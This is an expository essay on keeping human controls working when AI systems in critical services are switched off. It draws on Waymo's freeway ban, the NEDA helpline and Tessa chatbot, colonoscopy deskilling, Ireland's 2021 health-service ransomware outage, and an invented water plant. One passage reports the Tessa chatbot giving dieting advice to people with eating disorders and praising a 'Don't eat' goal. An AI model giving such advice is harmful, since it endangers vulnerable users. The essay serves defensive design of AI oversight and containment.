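Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary cut of half the fleet. It can now restrict the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours of operation, or require a human test driver on board.

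A ban on one type of road avoids much of the difficulty that San Francisco had in December, because software can plan routes on other streets and no car has to stop in traffic to comply. However, trips take longer. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving technology, who told The New York Times that the restriction would affect airport trips most. Koopman still supported it.

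A narrow restriction may not cover every place where the fault can occur. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that freeway service returned in July. About four months later the cars were in a closed work zone again, so the repair had not fully worked. City streets also have roadworks, though at lower speeds, and a car that misreads a closure on a freeway could misread one there. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before it considers lifting the ban.

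### What a long suspension costs

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, as the company maintains, taking them off the road also carries a safety risk. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports the company's claim that its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. Waymo told the March hearing that in San Francisco its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

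The effect of a suspension on injury crashes depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 100,000 miles a day in a city where human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have 0.4 injury crashes a day, and the robotaxis, with 82% fewer, would have about 0.07. If people drove all the miles the fleet gave up, a 12-hour suspension would add about 0.16 injury crashes, and a four-month suspension would add about 39.

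Some of those trips would go to buses or trains, which would reduce the harm from suspending service. A more serious problem is that 82% is an average over all kinds of driving, while responders suspend service when the conditions or the cars are unusual. The figure also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. It is of little help in deciding whether the cars should have stayed on the road during a blackout, but it is a strong reason not to keep a fleet parked for months when a narrower restriction would address the danger.

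Baidu's return to Wuhan followed that pattern, though only after four months. By August people could book Apollo Go again in some outlying districts, where the roads are simpler and quieter than in the centre. FintecDaily found that users in one district completed rides, while those in another could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

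## When the manual alternative exists only on paper

While Baidu's cars were off the road, people in Wuhan could still take a bus or a taxi. Other services lose their manual fallback long before anything goes wrong with the AI, though the incident plan may still list that fallback years later. If responders then switch off the AI, they have no replacement for it.

A fallback can lack staff, skill, capacity or information.

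| What is missing | At the invented water plant | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The plant cut the night operator's post after the assistant arrived | The plan still says "the operator on shift" |
| Skill | The operator last set a pump by hand three years ago | The operator's certificate is still valid |
| Capacity | One person can dose one pump by hand, and the plant now has six | Staff test the panels one at a time |
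| Information | Only the assistant works out how much chlorine the river water needs | The figure appears on the ordinary control screen |

An inspector who checks only that the manual panel works would miss all four.

### The end of a staffed helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with a changing group of 90 to 165 volunteers. On 31 March 2023, four days after the staff formally notified NEDA of their union, the charity told them it would lay them off in June. It expected to switch to a chatbot called Tessa around 1 June. NEDA denies that the union influenced the decision.

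Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on weight loss can reinforce an eating disorder, even though many people would find this advice unremarkable. NEDA learned of the problem on the night of Monday 29 May, according to a statement quoted in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), and took Tessa down the next day.

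By 2 June NEDA was running neither its helpline nor its chatbot, Tessa, but sources disagree about when the helpline closed. WHYY and the charity that later took over the phone number date the closure to May. A union statement published by Harper (2023), in *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do*, dates it to 1 June, two days after NEDA withdrew the chatbot. If the helpline closed in May, Tessa may have run for a while with no staffed line beside it.

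Removing Tessa was quick and probably the right choice, because NEDA had no clearly safe version to return to. The researchers who designed Tessa gave it only prewritten answers. Cass, the company that operated it, added a feature in 2022 that could generate new ones. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA says nobody told it. But the prewritten version had faults too. In the designers' research, one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, and the chatbot congratulated the user on the hard work.

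NEDA still had an online screening tool and a map of resources, but nobody to answer the phone. According to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders' *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023), the Alliance acquired NEDA's old number and redirected it to its own helpline, where licensed therapists answer. By November 2023, calls to the Alliance's helpline had risen 75% from the year before, and it had hired more therapists and extended its hours. NEDA's *Get Help* page directs people to that helpline, two others, and a national crisis line.

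NEDA later said its decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate, and denied suggesting that a chatbot could offer the same human connection. Even if that is so, the effect on containment was the same, because the charity could switch off the chatbot in a day but could hardly rebuild a team and a volunteer roster that fast.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Staff who remain may still do the work less well without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Specialists judge a doctor's performance partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

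Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

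| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share with at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That is a relative drop of about a fifth, or 60 fewer patients per 1,000 with a detected adenoma. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

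The design can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period, so the patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

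Even with the AI on, the detection rate was lower than before the AI arrived, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Either the doctors had got worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) published a reply in the same journal that December. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions in random order. No such trial appears to have reported results yet.

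If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier breast-screening experiment in which physicians detected less when they merely expected AI support.

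The difference matters for containment because concentration might return once people know the AI will be off for a week, while a lost skill takes practice to regain. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without, so their results are a poor guide to a long shutdown.

Some people never learned the manual method. In *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023), Irish health workers describe what happened when their computers shut down in 2021. Many staff had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to teach them.

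### Ireland's health service without computers

The Irish shutdown tested paper fallback across a whole country, though it involved no AI. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals used ransomware to encrypt files on the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides public health care to about five million people. The HSE then switched off all its computer systems and disconnected its national network from the internet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that this removed the attackers' access. The shutdown also cut off patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones.

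Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*, add details from cancer care.

| Service | What happened | How long the disruption lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care and ambulances | Both continued | Ambulances had no disruption |
| COVID-19 vaccination | Continued, with the online system off briefly | A few hours |
| Chemotherapy | Mostly continued, because national electronic prescribing didn't exist yet | Little disruption, except when combined with radiotherapy |
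| Other hospital care | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services on the first day | Varied by hospital |
| Radiotherapy | Stopped at all five public centres, interrupting 513 patients' treatment | All five had restarted by 30 May, but were at half capacity in early June |
| Access to stored scans in radiotherapy | Staff used images on disc | Four months until access was consistent |

Recovery was slow even after the attackers released a decryption key on 20 May. The HSE had restored about half of its applications by 14 June and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September.

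Radiotherapy departments still had skilled staff but lacked the information they needed to treat patients. A treatment machine needs a plan that specifies where to aim and how much radiation to give, and it receives the plan from a computer system. With that system off, departments couldn't tell which patients were mid-treatment, so they appealed through the national media for patients to call. Staff then asked callers how many sessions they had already had, contacted family doctors and searched confidential waste bins for notes. One clinician told Moore and colleagues that "we literally had only our memories to rely on" when reconstructing very high-dose treatments.

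Other departments had the same difficulty in milder forms. One hospital couldn't tell who had an appointment unless the patient brought the letter. Some maternity hospitals had planned for a brief loss of their electronic records, but not for weeks without them. Moore and colleagues report that backup systems held only basic patient data covering 7 to 15 days, which soon went out of date.

Services that still used paper did best. Staff in some of them called the effect "negligible", and PwC concluded that such services were arguably the best equipped for a long outage. Moore and colleagues spoke to only 36 people, who had volunteered, but the review and the experience of chemotherapy departments support the same conclusion.

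It is hard to say how much of the disruption came from containment. HSE managers told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems, so many of them would have been unusable even if no one had switched them off. PwC also found too little data to measure the harm to patients, partly because the pandemic was straining hospitals at the same time.

Switching off an AI system would usually remove much less, because the records and phones would still work. The cases are more alike when the AI produces the information itself. If an AI writes a ward's patient summaries and nobody keeps the underlying notes in readable order, staff who switch it off may face a small version of the Irish problem. They can reduce the risk by saving the latest summaries, with their sources and time of writing, where staff can read them without the AI.

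### A thousand cases an hour

A fallback can have trained people and good information and still be too small. Suppose a health service uses AI to answer 1,000 patient messages an hour, 50 of them urgent. When the AI is switched off, 40 nurses take over. Each needs 12 minutes per message, so together they can answer 200 an hour.

The backlog grows by 800 messages an hour. After six hours, 6,000 messages have arrived, the nurses have answered 1,200, and 4,800 are waiting. If the nurses work in order of arrival, a message that comes in *t* hours after the shutdown will wait 800*t* ÷ 200 = 4*t* hours, so someone who writes at the end of the sixth hour will wait 24 hours.

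Only 300 urgent messages arrive in those six hours, a quarter of the number the nurses can answer. But if urgent messages are spread evenly through the queue, nurses working in order of arrival will have reached just 60 of them.

They therefore have to sort the messages, and sorting takes time away from answering.

| Time to sort each message | Nurses needed for sorting | Messages the others can answer each hour | Urgent messages waiting after six hours |
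|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 0 | 200 | 240 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 117 | Almost none |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 33 | 100 |

Nurses can spend at most 1.8 minutes sorting each message. At that speed, sorting takes 30 nurses, and the other ten can just keep up with the urgent messages. Even at one minute per message, the nurses fall behind again if the sorters mark more than about 7% of the routine messages as urgent. If the sorters miss one urgent message in ten, after six hours the routine pile will include messages from 30 people who need help quickly.

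In normal times the AI would probably do the sorting, so the 40 nurses might look sufficient if the plan assumes they receive a list of urgent cases, but shutting off the AI also removes that list. Keeping only the sorting function running would help if the fault were elsewhere, but responders may not yet know where it is. A safer design puts a few fixed questions on the message form, such as whether the patient has chest pain, and uses ordinary software to move anyone who answers yes to the front. This keeps working with the AI off, though it will miss some urgent cases.

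Irish radiotherapy departments could decide which patients to treat first without a computer. They used existing categories from the Royal College of Radiologists, which prioritise cancers whose outcomes are known to worsen when treatment is prolonged. In Dublin's public centres, patients in the top category resumed treatment after gaps of one to three working days, and those in the second after three to six. Staff still needed to know each patient's diagnosis, which is why they were searching the bins. PwC found that the HSE had not prepared a similar ranking of its clinical systems, so response teams couldn't at first concentrate on the most important repairs.

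The backlog also outlasts the shutdown. If the AI returns after six hours and can answer 1,200 messages an hour, it can answer only 200 old ones an hour while keeping up with new arrivals, so clearing the backlog of 4,800 takes another 24 hours. Irish radiotherapy departments made up for lost sessions by treating patients six days a week.

### Paying for people who wait

Managers can reasonably object that manual capacity is expensive and mostly idle. To answer every message by hand, the hypothetical health service would need 200 nurses on duty at all times, 160 more than it has. At $40 an hour, the extra nurses would cost about $56 million a year. If the AI is off for a total of 24 hours a year, that comes to about $2.3 million for each hour they are needed. They would also get little practice, so their skills could fade.

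Manual work isn't always safer either. PwC found that carrying handwritten laboratory forms around Irish hospitals raised the risk of delays and errors. NEDA made a similar case against its own helpline. Contacts had more than doubled during the pandemic, and many callers were suicidal or in medical danger, but the volunteers had no crisis training. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and people could wait 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message. These are good reasons not to count the helpline as an adequate fallback for people in crisis, but weaker reasons for closing it before another staffed service was ready to take its callers.

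A second automated system could cost less and handle the full volume. CISA and its partners accept conventional automation as a fallback, as well as manual operation. A simple example is the plant's dosing trip, which stops the pump faster than a person could and needs no practice.

A second system is vulnerable through anything it shares with the first. Suppose each of two systems is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a common supplier or network, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The Irish attackers could move between organisations because the national network had few internal barriers, so a standby system on the same network might well have gone down too.

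Resilient computers are expensive too. Although paper had worked, PwC recommended rebuilding the HSE's technology with fallbacks for major failures. It expected this to cost several times what the HSE was then spending on technology and resilience.

The cost objection is convincing against a manual copy of the whole service, but much less so against a manual fallback for urgent cases. If nurses in the invented health service spent a minute sorting each message and answered only the urgent ones, the service would need 27 nurses, fewer than it already has. A second automated system could handle the routine messages, or they could wait.

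A service can also borrow capacity from other providers. In January 2021 the HSE had agreed to use private hospitals if COVID-19 overwhelmed its own. After the attack it extended the agreement to other care, and private centres treated some of the interrupted radiotherapy patients. This worked because the private centres' computers were unaffected, although staff had to scan those patients again and make new treatment plans. Borrowing fails when both providers depend on the same supplier. Flavin and colleagues cite an attack a month earlier on a widely used radiotherapy records system in the United States, which disrupted cancer centres across the country at the same time.

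## Designing and testing containment that leaves human controls working

Irish hospitals discovered much of what depended on their computers only after the computers were off. A team can find most such dependencies in advance by checking every containment action against every critical non-AI control:

1. List the critical non-AI controls.
2. Trace what each one needs to work, such as power, a network, a login, a display, data and staff.
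3. List the containment actions and everything each one cuts off.
4. Mark every case where an action cuts something that a control needs.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance on isolating vital OT from other networks, sets out a similar sequence. Operators identify the systems a service can't run without, map every connection to them, build points where staff can cut those connections, and test the plan. They also work out how much of the service their most important customers need. At the invented water plant, a hospital's daily water use might determine how much water staff must be able to treat by hand. The guidance covers OT in general, not AI, but the mapping works the same way.

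### Tracing what each control needs

Suppose the plant has replaced its hard-wired manual panel with a touchscreen. The touchscreen signs in to the pump's controller automatically, using the account engineers set up for the assistant.

| What it needs | Manual panel | Alarms | Independent dosing trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Pump-house supply | Control-room supply, with a battery | Its own supply |
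| Network | None, because a cable runs straight to the controller | Plant network | None |
| Login | The assistant's account | None | None |
| Display | Its own screen | Control-room screens | None |
| Data | The correct pump rate, which the assistant now calculates | Readings from the main chlorine sensor | Readings from its own sensor |
| Staff | Someone in the pump house | Someone in the control room | Nobody |

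The shared login is easy to miss because nobody types a password at the panel. If an office server checked the panel's login, cutting the plant off from the office would lock the panel. The Australian Signals Directorate lists other services that operational technology often shares with office systems, including time signals, storage, backups and the servers that translate computer names into addresses.

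No single person is likely to know all of this. Saul recommends that incident responders, machine-learning engineers and business owners check containment plans together. At a plant, the electrician and safety engineer would also need to take part. Safety and security specialists work from separate standards. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on applying the two sets together, includes clauses on trade-offs and incident readiness.

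### Checking each action against each control

The team can now go through the six actions in the plant's containment plan.

| Action | Manual panel | Alarms | Independent dosing trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the dosing prompt | Works | Works | Works |
| Block the manuals | Works | Works | Works |
| Freeze the configuration | Works | Work, but staff can't change the alarm limits | Works |
| Revoke the dosing tool's account | **Lost through the shared login** | Work | Works |
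| Cut the plant network | Works | **Lost through the shared network** | Works |
| Full shutdown | Works, but the operator has to find the correct rate | Work | Works |

A full shutdown does less damage here than revoking one account. It stops the assistant's programs but leaves the account active, so the panel can still sign in. A narrow action against the AI can therefore do more harm to the people who rely on the controls. If the plant's shutdown procedure also revoked the account, the panel could no longer sign in, so the team should check each step of a procedure separately.

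How engineers carry out the other actions also matters. Blocking the assistant's access to the manuals is harmless if engineers remove them from the list it searches, but deleting them from the shared drive may leave the operator without instructions for the panel.

Operators may also take several actions in one incident. If they revoke the account and cut the network, they lose both the panel and the alarms, and only the trip remains. Two actions can also disable a control that would still work after either one alone. Suppose the alarms had a backup route that used a mobile link to the assistant's server, which then texted the operator. The alarms would still reach the operator by text after a network cut, and over the network after a full shutdown, but they would not get through if both actions were taken. Six actions make only 15 pairs, so the team can check them all.

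### Redesigning the panel and the alarms

To fix the panel, an electrician installs a dial and a selector switch beside the touchscreen. When the switch is set to "local", the dial operates the pump directly, bypassing the controller, so nobody has to log in. The touchscreen also gets its own account.

To fix the alarms, the electrician runs a separate cable from the chlorine sensor to a horn and a lamp in the control room, which have their own battery. The plant also prints a chart of pump rates and exempts alarm limits from the configuration freeze. The team then runs the check again.

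| Action | Manual panel | Alarms | Independent dosing trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the dosing prompt | Works | Work | Works |
| Block the manuals | Works | Work | Works |
| Freeze the configuration | Works | Work, and staff can change the limits | Works |
| Revoke the dosing tool's account | Works, because the dial needs no login | Work | Works |
| Cut the plant network | Works | Horn and lamp work, but the screens go blank | Works |
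| Full shutdown | Works, with the printed chart | Work | Works |

At this plant the trip cuts the pump's power directly, so it works with the switch in either position. If it worked by signaling the controller to stop the pump, the redesign would have created a new fault, because turning the switch to "local" stops the pump from responding to the controller and would have disabled the trip. The horn indicates only that the chlorine is out of range, so the control room needs a handheld tester to find out by how much.

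A one-way link could also keep the screens working. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations with several sites to identify data flows whose loss could create unsafe conditions and exempt them from isolation. Equipment such as a data diode, which lets data travel only one way, can protect those flows. The plant could use one to send chlorine readings to the control room without letting any command back in. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incorrectly installed diode can harm operations, for example by dropping replies that some equipment expects.

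### Design rules and what they cost

The redesign applies several general rules, each of which has a price.

| Rule | At the plant | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | One switch stops the assistant's commands and another stops the pump | Staff can confuse them under pressure |
| Separate credentials | The assistant, the touchscreen and the control-room program each have an account | More keys to issue, renew and revoke |
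| A control path outside the AI | The dial is wired to the pump | Wiring, upkeep, and no record of who turned the dial |
| Displays that work without the AI | The horn and lamp take their signal from the sensor | Two sets of readings, which may disagree |
| A defined state when AI commands cease | The controller returns to a preset rate | The preset may be wrong for that day's water |
| Operator authority over AI features | Staff can switch AI dosing off without calling the supplier | Harder contract negotiations, and possibly a higher fee |

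Boeing's 737 MAX did not have separate switches for the automation and the pilots' own trim control. The Japan AI Safety Institute's isolated control interface is a software control path outside the AI. Separate credentials also help investigators, and CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

Some of these rules already exist for ordinary automation. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's provisions for water plants that sometimes run unattended list manual override of all treatment operations, battery backup for control systems, and an alarm for chemical dosing that leaves its desired range. A plant that meets such rules has less to build, but must still check that the AI hasn't added a dependency.

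The defined state needs the most thought. Engineers can have the assistant's server send the controller a signal every few seconds, and have the controller take over if the signal stops for 30 seconds. The controller should probably then switch to a preset rate, provided that an alarm also calls an operator, because the preset may be too low when the river is muddy. Holding the last rate would continue any overdose, and stopping the pump would let untreated water leave the plant.

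This timer won't respond to every containment action. If staff suspend only the dosing prompt, the server keeps running and sending its signal, so the pump stays at its last rate. The instructions for suspending the prompt therefore have to include setting the pump.

Authority over AI features also depends on where the off switch is. If staff can disable AI dosing only through the supplier's website, cutting the internet connection leaves them unable to disable it. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether their products can run without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. The plant can test the supplier's answer by disconnecting the internet and trying to switch the feature off. It should also check that the feature stays off after the next software update.

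Software settings can imitate some of this separation at a lower price. For example, a virtual network divides one set of cables and switches into several networks that are supposed to stay apart. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this only minimally effective for separating vital systems from others, and accepts it as a temporary measure. It wants vital OT to share no active equipment with other networks, which is expensive, so a small plant could reasonably start with the dial and the horn.

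### Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Dependency tracing finds only the links that someone thinks to look for. To account for the links it misses, functional safety engineers use the beta-factor model, which divides a safeguard's failures into independent failures and a fraction, β, that come from a cause shared with other safeguards.

Suppose the alarms and the trip each fail on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs them. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

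0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If 10% of failures are shared, β is 0.1. Both safeguards then fail either through the shared cause or through two separate faults at once:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The plant loses both safeguards about 11 times as often as it would if they were independent, and more than 90% of those losses come from the shared cause. Separating the safeguards therefore helps more than improving them or adding more.

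| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared cause | 0.0010 |
| Halve the failure probability of each safeguard | 0.0005 |
| Reduce shared failures from 10% to 1% | 0.0002 |

A β of 10% may even be too low. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, by the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standard IEC 61508 lists 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, such as sensors and valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on a review of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of 11% to 20% for seven groups of safety equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. At 20%, the chance of losing both of the plant's safeguards is about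 0.0021.

These values come from ordinary equipment, not AI, and they varied a lot between installations. They also describe components of the same kind, such as a set of gas detectors, so an alarm and a trip that use different equipment may share fewer causes of failure. Hauge and colleagues group the causes under design, environment, and operation and maintenance. To reduce shared causes in each group, the plant could buy its two chlorine sensors from different makers, install them in different places, and have different people calibrate them on different days.

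Engineers have to remove the shared links they find and use the beta factor (β) only for those they may have missed. If one cable carries both the alarms and the trip's signal, unplugging it during containment disables both every time, not in the 10% of cases that a β of 10% would imply.

### Who may order containment

The plant's table also shows which actions the operator on shift can take alone, and which need a named manager's approval because they disable a critical control. Before the redesign, the operator would have needed the manager's approval to revoke the account or cut the network. With the dial and the horn in place, the operator can do either alone, which saves time as well as preserving control.

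Saul similarly wants approval levels to reflect business impact as well as technical severity. At the original plant, revoking one account would have locked the panel, even though it looks like a routine technical step.

A security analyst in another city may want to cut the network while the operator is adjusting the pump. Neither has enough information to decide alone, because only the analyst can see the attack and only the operator can see the water. A workable rule lets the analyst take any action that doesn't disable a control, and leaves any action that does to people at the plant. If nobody there answers the phone, the analyst can still disable the assistant's dosing tool.

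NCSC recommends separation of duties, so that no single person or system has complete control of a critical function. This is a good rule for granting permissions and for restarting the AI. At least two people should have to agree to a restart, but one person should be able to stop the AI, because requiring a second approval would mostly add delay. NCSC also wants any attempt to use an emergency account that bypasses normal security to set off the security team's highest-priority alarm.

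### When responders depend on the same AI

Responders increasingly use AI themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using AI to gather data for the first assessment of an incident and to summarise evidence. The coalition also warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools, and recommends precautions such as running these tools in an isolated environment.

If the plant's security team searches its logs with the same model that the assistant uses, a full shutdown may also disable the search. If the team leaves the model on, a fault or an attack may distort its log summaries, which is worse than having no summaries because responders may act on false information. Before relying on a summary, the team can check its times, commands and account names against the raw logs.

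The simplest precaution is to add the incident plan, log search and team messages as columns in the dependency table. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping a secure paper copy of the isolation plan and arranging emergency communications in advance. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* repeats the paper-copy advice for the water sector. The copy should include telephone numbers and the steps for each containment action, and someone has to replace it whenever the plan changes.

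A second AI from another supplier could take over some of the work, but only if it doesn't share the first AI's cloud or login. Responders should still be able to find the last 20 pump commands without any AI.

### Drills with the AI switched off

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), written with other US agencies, tells operators to practise running OT by hand and to test failsafes and standby systems routinely. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with practical drills that test containment and measure response times. The plant could build up to a full drill in stages:

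1. Staff talk through an overdose, using the paper plan.
2. They carry out every action in the table with the pump disconnected from the water supply, and check each control after each action.
3. They switch the assistant off on a quiet day and dose by hand. A second operator checks each rate, and the drill stops if the chlorine approaches an agreed limit.
4. They repeat the drill at night, without the engineer who knows the system best.

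Small tests can miss shared dependencies, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together. At the plant, the panel and the horn might each work on the backup generator but overload it when both run at once.

Short drills also can't show how long people can keep going. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to isolate vital OT for three months while keeping critical services running. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA asks for weeks or months. A two-hour drill reveals a locked panel, but not a shortage of trained staff or a supplier that accepts orders only from the assistant. Operators could run the plant by hand for a weekend and use the results to estimate what three months would require.

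During a drill, a tired operator might set a wrong dose that the assistant would have got right. This risk is a reason to have a second person check each dose, but it doesn't justify waiting for a real incident to find out whether the panel works.

Few results from containment tests have been published. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and the Coalition for Secure AI all recommend tests, but their guidance doesn't include how long real teams took or which controls they lost. Operators therefore have little to compare their own results with, and much of the available evidence comes from unplanned outages such as Ireland's.

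### What to measure

Suppose in one drill the pump receives a command for twice the correct rate at 10:00. The alarm sounds at 10:02. The operator revokes the assistant's account at 10:06, walks to the panel, and returns the pump to the correct rate by 10:21. During the drill someone unplugs the wrong cable, and the horn doesn't work for nine minutes.

| Measure | How to take it | Result |
|---|---|---|
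| Time to contain | From the wrong command until the controller rejects a test command from the assistant | 6 minutes |
| Time to manual control | From the wrong command until a person has set the pump and confirmed its rate | 21 minutes |
| Controls lost | Each control that stopped working, and for how long | The horn, for 9 minutes |

A team that recorded only the time to contain would report six minutes, although the pump ran at double the rate for another 15. Overdosed water starts to leave this plant after 40 minutes, so the 21-minute time to manual control left a margin of 19 minutes.

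The slowest result matters more than the average. If nine drills take 20 minutes and one takes 50, the average is 23 minutes, but the 50-minute drill lets overdosed water out. Even if all ten drills finish in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

A team that knows its manager is tracking how long containment takes may rush or skip checks. It helps to also count wrong doses during manual operation and record how often staff stopped an assistant that was working properly.

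### Conditions for switching back on

Some water regulations treat stopping and restarting differently. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment*, equipment may shut down a water treatment process automatically only if the restart procedures are manual. The main exception is for plants that treat only groundwater in processes not exposed to contamination, which must be allowed to start up automatically. Manual restart also suits AI incidents, because whatever caused the shutdown may still be present.

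The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with verification criteria, required approvals and closer monitoring. Before the plant's assistant returns to work, staff should be able to confirm that:

- The pump is running at the rate they expect, and no locks, queued jobs or orders remain from before the shutdown.
- Engineers have removed the cause, or have blocked the harmful action if they don't know the cause.
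- The assistant has new credentials if anyone could have copied the old ones.
- Staff have removed temporary measures, such as emergency accounts and extra firewall rules.
- The panel, alarms and trip have all passed a test since the last change to the system.
- The operator on shift knows what result would mean switching the assistant off again.

Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should approve the restart. If the plant has also been cut off from other networks, staff need to install missed security updates and check any memory sticks they used to move files. The Australian Signals Directorate lists missed updates and the use of memory sticks as risks of isolation.

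Engineers can then restore the assistant's functions one at a time. It might begin by summarising logs, then suggest doses, then change the dose with an operator's approval, and only later act alone. Each step needs its own test and decision. If engineers never find the cause, the assistant can stay at the stage of suggesting doses.
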